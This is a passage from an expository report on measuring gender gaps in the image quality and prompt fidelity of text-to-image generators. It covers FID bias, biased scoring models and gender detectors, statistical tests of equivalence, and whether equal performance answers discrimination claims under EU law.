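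Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, worked out how the bias depends on the number of generated images, N. To a good approximation, the expected score is

FID(N) = FID(∞) + K/N,

where FID(∞) is the score for an unlimited number of images and K depends on the generator. Figures in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) illustrate the effect for generated faces. The FID was 11.65 with 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images, and 8.31 with 10,000 of each. If a tester had 5,000 images of women and 10,000 of men, bias alone could produce a gap of 3.3 points in favour of men. Assuming the formula also holds when both sets grow together, K is about 33,400 and FID(∞) is about 5.0, so more than half of the higher score was bias.

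Using the same number of images for each gender does not solve the problem, because K can differ between genders. A hypothetical model might have an FID(∞) of 5 and a K of 40,000 for women, and an FID(∞) of 6 and a K of 30,000 for men.

| Images per gender | FID for women | FID for men | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 13.0 | 12.0 | Men |
| 10,000 | 9.0 | 9.0 | Neither |
| 20,000 | 7.0 | 7.5 | Women |
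| Unlimited | 5.0 | 6.0 | Women |

Chong and Forsyth found a reversal like this between two separately trained models with the same architecture. They propose computing FID at several values of N, plotting the scores against 1/N, and extending the line to 1/N = 0. In their tests, they computed 15 scores from a pool of 50,000 images. Another option is the Kernel Inception Distance, which uses the same kind of features but has an unbiased estimator. Chong and Forsyth suggest that few researchers have adopted it because its results vary more from sample to sample.

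Having too few photographs biases FID, and generating more images does not remove that bias. This matters when comparing genders because photographs of male nurses or female roofers may be scarce. A tester can at least use the same number of photographs for women and men, and process all the images the same way, since FID is also sensitive to how software resizes them.

The gender mix of the photographs matters too. Suppose a tester compares the generated images of each gender with the same collection of photographs, in which 80% of the people are men. If d is the distance between the average features of men and of women, even a generator that draws both perfectly will have a first term of (0.2d)² = 0.04d² for men and (0.8d)² = 0.64d² for women, which is 16 times as large.

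Separate collections avoid this problem, but they may contain different kinds of photograph. If a search for one gender returns studio portraits and a search for the other returns news pictures, a model that generates studio portraits will score better for the first gender. The tester can check for this by holding back some of the real photographs in each collection and computing their FID against the rest. If the real photographs of women score worse than those of men, at least part of the gap in the model's scores comes from the photographs.

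### FID scores for gender-explicit prompts

Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, computed FID for women and men in a range of occupations. They tested DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion v1, generating 250 images for each gender-explicit prompt, such as "female doctor", and comparing them with Bing image search results for the same phrase.

With few exceptions, the score was better for the gender that the model drew more often when the prompt named no gender. With DALL-E 2, images of men scored better for chief executives, roofers, crane operators and bus drivers, and images of women scored better for nurses, childcare workers, primary school teachers and administrative assistants. For an announcer, DALL-E 2's FID (lower is better) was 164 when the prompt named a man, 201 when it named no gender and 237 when it named a woman.

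These results are the most direct evidence of a gender gap in quality, but they do not show that individual pictures were worse. Most of the female announcers looked East Asian, and Naik and Nushi suggest that this lack of variety may be one of the main causes of the poor score. A user would notice the lack of variety only after generating several pictures of a female announcer.

The samples were also very small for FID. The covariance matrix of 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and 250 images are too few to estimate them well. With the K of 33,400 from the earlier example, the bias at this size would be about 134 points. The formula is too rough at this size to correct the published scores, but it suggests that the bias could account for much of them. The bias probably doesn't explain why women did worse as announcers, because K tends to be smaller when images vary less.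 The Bing photographs are harder to rule out as a cause, since a search for "male nurse" may return a different kind of picture from a search for "female nurse".

Some of the quality gap may come from images that don't show the requested gender. When Naik and Nushi asked Stable Diffusion for a male administrative assistant, 60% of the images showed women, as did 53% of the images for a male receptionist. Men appeared in 24% of the images for a female police officer and 19% of those for a female roofer. FID compares these images with photographs of the requested gender, so a mismatch can worsen the score even if the image is sharp. To isolate quality, the tester would have to compare only images that show the requested gender and report the mismatches separately. DALL-E 2 made fewer of these errors, about 5% in the examples Naik and Nushi give, so its quality gap is harder to explain this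 way.

### Measurements on newer models

Newer studies often measure both gender and quality without comparing quality between genders. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) tested five models, including DALL-E 3, FLUX.1-dev and Midjourney v6.1, on 151 occupations in English and German. It computed one FID for each model by comparing its images with a standard collection of face photographs. DALL-E 3 had the best score, 77.3, and the worst was 105.8.

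Their data would allow only a rough comparison by gender. The German prompts include feminine forms, such as "Buchhalterin" for a female accountant, but the masculine form can refer to an accountant of either gender. With four images per prompt, each model has at most 604 images from feminine prompts, too few for a reliable FID. No-reference scores or human ratings would suit the data better because they do not require estimating a covariance matrix.

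*Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (2025) sorts 2,000 images from each of three models, including Stable Diffusion 3 and SDXL, into male, female and low quality. On average, 63.6% of the images were male and 24.2% female, which leaves about 12% in the low-quality group. The paper recommends removing the low-quality images before analysing gender. That makes sense when counting women and men, but a test of equal performance needs those images because they are the failures it is trying to measure. Using prompts that specify a gender, a tester could compare the share of low-quality images for women with the share for men. This comparison would be easier to interpret than FID, and lack of variety would not affect it.

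### Attractiveness and ratings of quality

Human ratings can introduce a gender gap in measured quality if raters mistake a person's attractiveness for image quality. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) tested this with 47 participants, who each ranked 20 sets of four faces. The instructions described the faces as AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Some participants had to rank the faces by image fidelity or quality, and others by aesthetic preference. Everyone then rated the attractiveness of each face from 0 to 100.

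Even when asked to judge quality, participants tended to rank the more attractive of two real photographs higher. The effect was stronger when the instruction mentioned aesthetic preference. In a simulated contest based on these rankings, attractive generated faces scored about 124 Elo points higher than less attractive real ones, which corresponds to winning about two thirds of the comparisons.

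Attractiveness can confound any comparison of output quality between genders. If a model draws women as more glamorous than men, raters may score the images of women higher for quality even if the rendering is the same. This is a realistic risk with current systems, since *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) found that faces from 27 image generators were generally more attractive than those in photographs. A tester can reduce the problem by asking raters about specific defects, such as blur or malformed hands, and by collecting attractiveness ratings separately.

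Preference models, which are trained to predict human preferences, show the same tendency. Mannering and colleagues changed 40 features of faces one at a time and recorded how the scores responded. Attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score in four of the five models, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.68. For one of those four, they also found a correlation of 0.35 on two collections of real photographs. In one example, four preference models scored an attractive face from Stable Diffusion v1.5, released in 2022, above an unattractive face from the 2026 model GPT-Image-2, although the older model's picture had visible flaws.

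Optimising for a preference score can make images match the prompt less closely. When Mannering and colleagues prompted the model PixArt-α with "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted the starting noise to raise the preference score, the average attractiveness of the faces rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate experiment, training generators on preference scores made the generated faces younger and more female.

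### Whose taste an aesthetic score reflects

The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor is a widely used program that estimates how much people would like an image, on a scale from 1 to 10. Developers used it to choose training images for early versions of Stable Diffusion, and researchers use it to judge generated images. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, examined a collection of about 1.2 billion images that the predictor had scored. They compared the captions of images above the common cut-off of 6.5 with the captions of the rest, using pointwise mutual information:

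PMI = log[P(word and score ≥ 6.5) / (P(word) × P(score ≥ 6.5))].

Images whose captions mentioned women passed the cut-off more often than chance would predict, while those whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were more likely to fall below it. Among the captions of images that passed, 15,706 contained "woman" or "women", 102 contained "gay" or "gays", and none contained "non-binary".

Taylor and colleagues traced these preferences to a small and unrepresentative group of raters. About 60% of the predictor's training images came from an English-language website for photography competitions, with ratings from 2002 to 2012. Another 34% were AI-generated, and 50 volunteers supplied 87.4% of the ratings for these. The remainder were images with logos or text, rated by 18 volunteers. Christoph Schuhmann, the founder of LAION, built the predictor alone and used what he called his "subjective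 taste" to decide how to combine the three sources.

The audit does not show that the predictor would score a picture of a woman higher than an otherwise identical picture of a man. Photographs whose captions mention women may more often be posed portraits with careful lighting, and the predictor may be responding to the posing and lighting. To isolate the effect of gender, a tester would have to change only the person in the picture.

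Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, made this kind of controlled change to skin tone, lightening or darkening the skin in a picture and leaving everything else alone. On generated faces, the LAION predictor strongly favoured darker skin. On real photographs, the effect was less than a sixth as large and in the opposite direction, and the predictor mostly gave lower scores to any altered image. Xu did not test gender, but the result suggests that testing a scorer only on generated faces can be misleading.

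Abdel Magid and colleagues tested gender using sets of images that differ mainly in the person's gender or race. They paired each image with prompts about occupations and measured the difference between the scores for women and men. The scorers tended to give higher scores to men in occupations where most US workers are men, and to women where most are women. They still gave men higher scores in many occupations with a female majority, but the reverse did not happen in occupations with a male majority. The effect was weaker when the picture included a uniform or a workplace.

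This resembles the pattern that Naik and Nushi found with FID, but here the scorer caused it. A tester who used one of these scorers could conclude that a model draws female roofers worse than male ones even if the pictures were equally good. Some of the scorers also measure how well the image matches the prompt, so the bias may lie in which images they match to the word "roofer".

A higher score does not always mean a better picture. PickScore is a model trained on users' choices between pictures. When Abdel Magid and colleagues adjusted images to raise their PickScore, the share classed as sexual or otherwise unsafe rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. A test that relied on PickScore would have recorded an improvement for both.

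### Damage from balancing the groups

Methods that even out the number of women and men can lower the quality of the images. In *Fair Queue*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and colleagues (2024) studied ITI-GEN, which uses example photographs to learn an addition to the prompt for each group. For instance, it compares photographs of women and men, and looks for an addition that shifts the prompt's embedding in the direction of the difference between them. It then uses the resulting prompts equally often. But the photographs can also differ in pose, hairstyle or accessories, and the learned prompts reflect these differences too. Some of the generated images contained several distorted faces, vague cartoons or dogs that didn't belong there.

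Teo and colleagues traced the damage to the first steps of generation, when the model sets the overall layout. With the learned prompts, the model's attention scattered across the picture, and unimportant words such as "of" and "a" had more influence than usual. To test this explanation, they took features that ordinary words describe well, such as smiling, and switched prompts partway through generation. The images were still damaged when the learned prompt came first and ordinary words second, but were good when the order was reversed.

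The fix, FairQueue, starts with the plain prompt, switches to the learned one, and then strengthens the influence of the learned words. The table compares the two methods' FID, averaged over five runs of 500 starting points each.

| Balanced feature | ITI-GEN | FairQueue |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 78.9 | 78.3 |
| Age (young or old) | 82.9 | 75.3 |
| Smiling | 88.6 | 80.0 |
| Gender and skin tone | 59.6 | 54.7 |

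For gender alone, the difference in FID is smaller than the variation between runs, so it is little evidence that balancing women and men damaged the images in a way FairQueue could repair. The damage was clearer for other features. Each score also covers both groups together, so it cannot show whether images of women or of men lost more quality. A developer who balances a model should therefore measure quality for each gender before and after the change.

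The timing of the switch is a compromise. In tests on smiling, Teo and colleagues got the best quality by switching after a fifth of the steps, and switching later made the groups much less balanced. A late switch carries a similar risk for gender, since Chakraborty and colleagues found that the gender present in the first steps tends to persist.

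## When a measured gap, or its absence, can be trusted

A measured gap between images of women and images of men may come from the generator, the program that scored the images, or chance. Scoring errors and chance can also hide a real gap. Generating more images reduces the effect of chance but doesn't correct scoring errors, so a tester has to deal with the two separately.

### Scorers that favour one gender

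Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024), in *Bias Begets Bias*, proposed a condition that a fair fidelity scorer should meet. Let s*(b, i) be the true fidelity of image i to prompt b, on a scale from 0 to 1, and s(b, i) the score that the program gives it. The scorer is multiaccurate within α if, for every relevant group of images,

|average of (s*(b, i) − s(b, i)) over the group| ≤ α.

For the prompt "doctor", the groups might be images of male doctors and images of female doctors. The scorer can be wrong about individual pictures, as long as its average error on each group is at most α.

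A scorer that meets this condition can still produce a gap between equally faithful groups. Suppose images of men and women both have a true average fidelity of 0.80, and α is 0.03. The scorer could score the men's images at 0.83 on average and the women's at 0.77, a gap of 0.06, or 2α. Errors of the same size can also hide a real gap of 0.06, making the measured gap zero.

To see whether CLIPScore has this problem, Kuchlous and colleagues collected photographs of male and female doctors and nurses from Google Images. They scored the whole collection against the prompt "doctor" and then against "nurse".

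| Prompt | Average score, men | Average score, women | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.800 | 0.780 | 0.020 |
| Nurse | 0.772 | 0.833 | −0.061 |

Using the same photographs for both prompts is a good control, because if the pictures of women had been worse, they would have scored lower both times. If the men and women matched "nurse" equally well, CLIPScore was wrong by at least 0.03 on average for one of the genders. Clothing could still explain part of the result, for instance if more of the men wore white coats and more of the women wore scrubs.

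Kuchlous and colleagues conclude that a generator drawing only male doctors and only female nurses would score over 5% higher than a balanced one. But their figures show an advantage of 1.3% for doctors and 3.8% for nurses, which exceeds 5% only if the two are added together.

They also found the bias in CLIP's text encoder alone. The embedding of "firefighter" was closer to "male firefighter" (cosine similarity 0.971) than to "female firefighter" (0.919). Nine of the 12 occupations they tested were closer to the male version, including teacher and librarian. They prove that such unequal distances limit how accurate the scorer can be, but only for images whose embeddings lie very near those of the gendered prompts. A tester can use the text check as a warning before generating any images, but it does not measure the scorer's error.

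Their proposed repair, called subclass-score, compares each image with a gendered version of the prompt for every gender and keeps the best result:

s(b, i) = max over genders g of s(g + b, i).

One method scores an image generated for "doctor" against both "male doctor" and "female doctor" and keeps the higher score. In a test on doctors and nurses, this score stayed roughly constant as the share of men changed. An alternative, which averaged the image embeddings before scoring them, was about as biased as the usual method.

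Kuchlous and colleagues acknowledge that images of men may lie closer to "male doctor" than images of women do to "female doctor", and that subclass-score does not correct this. The same error would affect a test of performance parity with gender-explicit prompts, because it makes the same comparison. Such a test also cannot use the maximum of the subclass scores. If the prompt asked for a female doctor and the model drew a man, the picture would get the high score for "male doctor" despite the mismatch.

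Multiaccuracy is a weak guarantee. Kuchlous and colleagues imagine a scorer that is always right about male doctors but gives every image of a female doctor 0.5. If the true fidelity of the women's images is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the scorer's average error is zero and it satisfies multiaccuracy. But with a good generator whose images all have a true fidelity of 0.9, the scorer would give the men's images 0.9 and the women's 0.5. A stricter condition, multicalibration, requires a small average error at every level of true fidelity. A tester should check the scorer on images about as good as the ones under test.

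### Human ratings as a check

Checking a scorer requires true scores. In practice these are human ratings, and automatic scores agree with them only loosely. Besides the correlation of 0.42 for CLIPScore, Lee and colleagues found correlations of 0.59 between FID and ratings of realism, and 0.39 between the LAION predictor and ratings of aesthetics. Squaring these correlations shows that the automatic scores account for about 18%, 35% and 15% of the variation in human ratings, respectively.

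Correlation with human ratings does not show whether a scorer favours one gender. A weakly correlated scorer may make equal errors on both, and one that matched the human ratings except for subtracting 0.2 points from every image of a woman could still correlate closely with them. The tester needs the average difference between the scorer's ratings and the human ratings, calculated separately for women and men. One correction per gender may not be enough, because the preference models that Abdel Magid and colleagues tested favoured different genders in different occupations.

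Quality scores can also depend on how the tester words a question. *Assessing the Reliability of Image Quality Metrics and Mitigating Quality Bias* (2026) describes a test on images designed to be equally good for women and men. Two question-answering models, PaliGemma and BLIP, judged whether each image was real or fake and whether the person's limbs were distorted. PaliGemma showed little difference between the genders on the first question and a relatively large one on the second, while BLIP showed the reverse. A quality scorer trained on faces also produced a larger gap than the same type trained on general images, so a specialised tool is not necessarily safer.

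### Errors in reading gender

The mismatch rate depends on a gender detector, a program that classifies the gender of the person in each image. *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* compares seven detectors with human labels on 6,000 images generated from neutral prompts. All seven were less accurate for women than for men. The table shows five of them, and its last column gives the gap in mismatch rates that each would produce, at these error rates, if the generator always drew the requested gender.

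| Detector | Men read correctly | Women read correctly | False gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 97.45% | 90.15% | 7.3 points |
| BLIP-2 | 98.82% | 88.33% | 10.5 points |
| FairFace | 98.69% | 88.26% | 10.4 points |
| MiVOLO | 98.80% | 81.44% | 17.4 points |
| Face++ | 98.12% | 77.06% | 21.1 points |

Gender may be easier to classify in images from gender-explicit prompts. Zhao and colleagues used BLIP-2 on such images from SDXL and found an overall mismatch rate of only 2.35%, so it must have classified the women in them much more accurately than the table suggests. Even so, if it misclassified 4% of the women and none of the men, its errors would account for the whole 3.87-point gap they reported.

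The effect on a real gap is easy to calculate. Let e(f) be the share of women that the detector reads as men, and e(m) the share of men that it reads as women. The measured mismatch rate for requests for women is then

M(f) × (1 − e(m)) + (1 − M(f)) × e(f),

where M(f) is the true rate. If the true rates are 4% for women and 1% for men, a detector with CLIP's error rates would report 13.4% and 3.4%, which turns a gap of 3 points into one of 9.9. It could also hide a gap. If the generator failed on 1% of requests for women and 8% of requests for men, the measured rates would be 10.7% and 9.6%, so the detector would make women look slightly worse served. A tester who knows the error rates can recover the true rate by subtracting e(f) from the measured one and dividing by 1 − e(f) − e(m). This works only if the error rates come from the same kind of image.

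The paper's most striking figure, a 26.95% overestimate of bias, has a different cause. It measures the imbalance between men and women under neutral prompts, and comes from one detector, CLIP-Prob, on one generator, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0. CLIP-Prob discards any image whose gender it classifies with less than 90% confidence. It classified 98.2% of the remaining images correctly, but it had discarded 80.9% of the images in which people could see the gender clearly.

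Part of the overestimate may come from small samples, which are often lopsided by chance. CLIP-Prob kept only about three of the 20 images per prompt. The bias score is the absolute difference between the numbers of men and women, divided by their total and averaged over prompts. A generator equally likely to draw a man or a woman would score about 0.18 on average with 20 images per prompt, but 0.5 with three. Plain CLIP assigns a gender to every image, even when nobody is visible, and it underestimated the imbalance for all three generators in the study.

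Detectors do worse still when part of the face is hidden. Alonso-Fernandez, Hernandez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation*, tested CLIP on 11,299 photographs of real people. With the full face visible, the best version identified 97.6% of the men and 93.7% of the women. When given only the area around the eyes, it identified 98.8% of the men but 54.9% of the women.

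The drop came mainly from the cut-off CLIP uses to assign gender. CLIP labels a picture male if it is more similar to the male description than to the female one, and pictures of women's eyes tended to fall on the male side. When Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues used photographs of known gender to move the cut-off, accuracy became 82.5% for men and 87.6% for women. Low resolution could not explain the drop, since CLIP classified women more accurately from full faces shrunk to a quarter of their size than from sharp pictures of the eyes.

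A surgical mask and cap hide much of the face too, so a detector might classify a correctly drawn female surgeon as a man. The eye pictures are a more extreme case, because a masked surgeon's build, clothing and perhaps hair remain visible. But a detector checked on ordinary portraits may still not work on masked faces.

*EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results. It compares CLIP's gender labels with those of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, on about 1,600 images from each of two generators. The labels matched on 98.4% of SDXL's images and 99.7% of SANA's. Two people also labelled a sample of 200 of these images, and each agreed with CLIP at least 97% of the time.

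Gaintseva and colleagues tested CLIP under much easier conditions than the seven-detector study did. Their prompts were of the form "a photo of a doctor", which normally produces one person with a visible face, and they left out images on which GPT-4o was uncertain. The prompts in the seven-detector study also described personalities, activities and places, and the detectors had to filter out unclear pictures themselves. CLIP therefore works reasonably well on simple portraits but poorly on masked or distant figures. Its accuracy on gender does not extend to other characteristics, since it agreed with GPT-4o on race for only 46% to 60% of the images.

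Even 98% agreement may be too low for a test of performance parity. On the SDXL images, CLIP misclassified about 2% of the people GPT-4o labelled as men. Recent generators draw the wrong gender in fewer than 3% of images, so the detector's errors can be as large as the gap under test. The direction can also change, since CLIP was slightly less accurate for men here.

Averages can also hide errors in a subgroup. *Evaluating Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) reports that a question-answering model was about equally accurate across genders, races and ages, except when identifying the gender of Black people. Poor image quality can cause errors too. *Assessing the Reliability of Image Quality Metrics and Mitigating Quality Bias* reports that image encoders often place badly drawn people in the wrong gender group, so a detector that uses one may record poor image quality as a failure to follow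 the prompt. Human labels for a sample of each gender in each kind of scene would reveal both problems.

### Deciding whether a gap is acceptable

Even a perfectly measured gap does not establish whether a model is fair. Smith and colleagues distinguish target fairness, which measures a model's distance from an ideal the researcher names, from threshold fairness, which adds a tolerance band and a rule for deciding whether the model falls within it. They consider target fairness adequate for exploratory work and for comparing models, but argue that calling a model fair, or fit for approval, requires a threshold fixed in advance and a test that allows for uncertainty. Otherwise a researcher can claim that any reduction in a gap makes the model fair.

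*INFELM* has been named among the clearest examples of threshold fairness, but its fidelity rule limits the overall error, not the gap between groups. A test of performance parity needs a limit on that gap, and the right limit depends on how the model is used. Two extra failures in every hundred requests may hardly matter to someone who picks the best of several pictures, but they matter more if a system publishes each picture automatically.

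Suppose the tester sets a band of 2 percentage points and finds mismatch rates of 4% for women and 1% for men. The measured gap is 3 points, which is outside the band, but another set of images might have given a different figure. A confidence interval shows how much the result could vary by chance. With n images per gender, the 95% interval is approximately

M(f) − M(m) ± 1.96 × √[M(f)(1 − M(f))/n + M(m)(1 − M(m))/n].

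If the tester repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true gap.

| Images per gender | 95% interval for the gap | Result with a 2-point band |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.3 to 7.3 points | Undecided; the model may even serve women better |
| 1,000 | 1.6 to 4.4 points | Women are worse served, but the gap may be within the band |
| 5,000 | 2.4 to 3.6 points | The gap exceeds the band |

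The formula assumes that the images are independent, but images from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose the 5,000 images per gender come from 50 prompts, with 100 images each, and the correlation between images from the same prompt is 0.05. They provide about as much information as 5,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.05), or 840, independent images. The interval widens to between 1.5 and 4.5 points, and the result is undecided again. Using more prompts with fewer images each reduces this problem. Comparing women and men within each prompt pair can also help, because some occupations produce more failures for both genders.

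The formula fails when there are no errors, because it gives an interval of zero width. If a model makes no mistakes in n independent images, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 1% for 300 images. Three of the four generators that Chakraborty and colleagues tested drew the requested gender every time, so any gap in their mismatch rates is probably small, though not necessarily zero.

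Testing many occupations separately creates the opposite risk. If a tester checks 83 occupations at the usual 5% significance level, about four will show a significant gap by chance even if the model treats women and men identically. The tester can require stronger evidence for each occupation, or repeat the test on the occupations that fail.

### Why "no significant difference" does not show equality

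Researchers often conclude that two groups are equal because a test found no significant difference between them, as in *Assessing the Reliability of Image Quality Metrics and Mitigating Quality Bias*. To find out which quality metrics were free of gender bias, the researchers needed images of women and men that were equally good. They generated pictures of people in ten professions and made five worse versions, for instance by halving the number of generation steps or adding more noise. They then scored the results with four no-reference quality models.

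The researchers used a bootstrap test, which resamples the measured images thousands of times to estimate how much a result varies by chance. They found a significant drop in quality after every change. They then tested whether quality had dropped by different amounts for women and men, found no significant differences, and concluded that the damage was consistent across genders.

The sizes of the differences do not support that conclusion. On MUSIQ, one of the four quality models, the mildest change lowered the average score by 0.38 points (p = 0.03), which the researchers counted as a real loss of quality. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no true difference. The harshest change lowered one gender's score by 0.59 points more than the other's (p = 0.13), but they counted this larger difference as parity. On WaDIQaM, a second quality model, they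 also treated a gender difference of 0.020 as parity and a drop of 0.016 as real.

The larger difference was not significant because gender gaps are harder to measure. Splitting the images by gender halves each sample, and subtracting one group's drop from the other's combines their uncertainties, so the standard error is about twice that of the overall drop. If the bootstrap results were roughly normal, the p-value of 0.13 implies a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 1.4 points. The average drop was about 2.5 points, so one gender could have lost 1.4 points more than the other, over half the average loss. A metric that correctly detected such a difference would look biased in the rest of the study.

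An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof by assuming that the gap is at least as large as the tolerance band unless there is enough evidence to reject that assumption. The usual version uses two one-sided tests, one for each end of the band. At the 5% level, the model passes if the whole 90% interval for the gap lies inside the band. In the MUSIQ example, the 90% interval reaches about 1.2 points, so the images would pass as equally degraded only if the researchers accepted a difference that large.

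A small test can fail to show equivalence even when the measured gap is zero. If a generator draws the wrong gender in one of 100 images for women and one of 100 for men, the 90% interval for the gap runs from about −2.3 to 2.3 points, too wide to fit within a band of ±2 points. An ordinary significance test would find no difference, and the tester might then declare the model fair. If both error rates were 4%, the tester would need about 520 images per gender to pass with equal measured rates, and about 1,650 to have an 80% chance of passing when the true rates are equal.

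These calculations allow for chance but not for errors in the detector. If human labels show that the detector could shift the gap by up to 1 point in either direction, the interval must lie between −1 and 1 to establish a true gap of less than 2 points. Testing more images doesn't correct the detector's errors. With CLIP's error rates from the seven-detector study, a test of 5,000 images per gender would give an interval of 8.9 to 11.0 points for the true gap of 3 points.

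## Does equal performance answer a charge of indirect discrimination?

Equal performance is a good answer to the charge that a generator serves women worse than men, but a poor one to the charge that it draws only men when a user asks for "a surgeon", because a test with gender-explicit prompts doesn't examine that behaviour. Whether either charge falls under discrimination law depends on the legal test and on how people use the images.

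### The legal test

In the European Union, the main rules come from directives, which each member state must put into effect through its own legislation. *Directive 2006/54/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006) covers sex discrimination in employment, and *Council Directive 2004/113/EC* (2004) covers it in goods and services offered to the public. Under both definitions, a practice that looks neutral discriminates indirectly if it would put people of one sex at a particular disadvantage compared with people of the other, unless it has an objective justification. A justification requires a legitimate aim and means that are appropriate and necessary.

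*Generative Discrimination* (Hacker, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, 2024), a legal analysis of generative AI, gives the example of a German company that demands flawless German for a job that doesn't need it. The demand applies to every applicant but may mostly exclude people of certain ethnic origins. A law firm might be able to justify the same demand because its lawyers have to draft precise documents. The employer's intent is irrelevant in both cases.

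Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably on grounds of sex than another person in a comparable situation. A generator would do this if it used the gender in users' account details to give men sharper pictures. A filter that refuses the prompt "a female swimmer" but accepts "a male swimmer" is different, because the gender word describes the person in the picture, not the user, and a man who types the first prompt also gets a refusal. Indirect discrimination is therefore the more natural charge. The filter treats all users alike, but it may hurt women more if they ask for pictures of women more often than men do.

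Hacker and colleagues suggest that a court could treat the whole generative system as the neutral practice. They compare it to a nightclub's decision to put bouncers on the door, which is neutral in general even if some bouncers occasionally discriminate. The court would then look at the system's overall effect on women and men.

That effect concerns people, while a performance test compares pictures. To connect the two, let p(w) be the share of women's requests that ask for a picture of a woman, and p(m) the share of men's requests that do. If M(f) and M(m) are the mismatch rates for pictures of women and of men, and every other request is for a man, the difference between the failure rates that women and men experience as users is

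[p(w) − p(m)] × [M(f) − M(m)].

Suppose 70% of women's requests and 40% of men's requests are for pictures of women, and the model draws the wrong gender in 4% of those pictures and 1% of the pictures of men. Women then experience failures in 3.1% of their requests and men in 2.2%, so a 3-point gap between pictures of women and pictures of men produces a 0.9-point gap between female and male users. If the model made this error equally often in both kinds of picture, women and men would experience failures at the same rate, whatever share of their requests was for pictures of women. To that extent, the equal-performance defence is sound. But this calculation assumes that women and men ask for similar scenes in similar words, which a test with standard prompts cannot confirm.

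Under the employment directive, the claimant must establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the defendant must then prove that there was none. A test that finds no significant difference is weak evidence for the defendant. An equivalence test, which checks whether the gap falls within a tolerance band, suits the defendant's burden better, but the tester chooses the band. Neither directive gives a figure for "particular disadvantage", so a court could find a gap of 2 points trivial in one setting and serious in another.

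A developer who cites equal performance is denying that the model disadvantages women. If the developer proves that women are no worse off, there is nothing to justify. But a developer whose model does serve women worse has to justify the gap on other grounds, for example by arguing that it comes from a filter against sexual images and that no less harmful filter would work.

### Media, advertising and education

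The goods and services directive does not cover education or the content of media and advertising. A European Parliament committee wanted the proposed directive to cover at least advertisements that state the terms on which people can obtain goods and services, according to *Equal treatment between women and men* (2004), the Parliament's summary of the committee's report. The exclusion in the adopted directive has no exception for these advertisements.

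This exclusion affects the two charges differently. A woman who gets worse pictures for her subscription is complaining about a service, since access to a public image generator is one, while a magazine reader who sees only male surgeons is complaining about media content. Pictures that a user generates but never publishes are harder to place, because the directive doesn't define media content. A developer could argue that everything a generator produces is content, but that reading would exempt the pictures its customers pay for.

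| Complaint | Directive that might apply | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A subscriber gets worse pictures of women | Goods and services | Showing that women are worse off as users |
| A magazine prints only male surgeons | None | Media exclusion |
| A hospital's recruitment leaflet shows only male surgeons | Employment | Showing an effect on access to jobs |
| A lecturer's slides show only male surgeons | Employment, if the course is vocational training | Showing an effect on access to the training |

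The employment directive bans discrimination in recruitment and vocational training, with no exclusion for media. Member states may also extend the scope of the directives, as Hacker and colleagues say Germany has done. They also note that a model a firm builds for a few selected partners may fall outside both directives, because it is neither an employment matter nor a service available to the public.

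### The argument from equal performance

Hacker and colleagues wrote in June 2024 that there was hardly any case law on discrimination by AI, let alone by generative AI. The developer's defence therefore has to stand largely on its own logic:

1. The only relevant disadvantage is a worse service.
2. Prompt fidelity and output quality capture how good the service is.
3. Fidelity and quality are equal for women and men.
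4. So the generator puts nobody at a disadvantage because of their sex.

### Disadvantages other than a worse service

The first premise is too narrow, because courts have recognised disadvantages that involve no defective service. In *Feryn* (2008), a company director said publicly that the firm would not hire immigrants. The Court of Justice of the European Union treated this as direct discrimination in access to employment, because such a statement can deter people from applying. Hacker and colleagues derive three conditions from this case and a later one about remarks on homosexual applicants. The statement must be public, have a real link to the employer's recruitment policy, and have a decisive influence on hiring, at least in the eyes of the affected group.

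A hospital recruitment leaflet whose generated pictures show only male surgeons is public and clearly linked to recruitment. But it doesn't say that the hospital will reject women, so it probably fails the condition of decisive influence. An indirect discrimination claim would have to show that the leaflet puts women at a disadvantage, perhaps with evidence that fewer of them applied because of it. Either way, proving that the generator draws excellent female surgeons on request would hardly help the hospital, since applicants only see the pictures in the leaflet.

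A disadvantage can also be non-material. In 2021 a regional court in Frankfurt ruled on a complaint about how a railway company addressed its customers, rather than about its train service. The company's website offered only the titles "Mr" and "Ms". The court found that this directly discriminated against non-binary customers, because the form made them deny their own identity.

The best reply is that courts still require a concrete disadvantage and don't always find one in cases about representation. In 2018 Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered a bank whose forms used the masculine word for "customer" for everyone. It ruled that a female customer had suffered no disadvantage, because common usage allowed the masculine form to refer to either sex. Hacker and colleagues take a similar view of what they call unbalanced content, such as a model that answers repeated requests for a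 chief executive almost entirely with white men. They accept that such pictures may influence hiring and social attitudes, but think the link to a legally recognised disadvantage will often be too weak or too hard to prove. They also think unbalanced content is generally neither direct discrimination nor harassment.

The developer may therefore win a case about pictures that show only male surgeons, even though the first premise is false. It would win because the claimant could not prove that the pictures had deprived women of anything the law protects, and equal performance would contribute little to the result.

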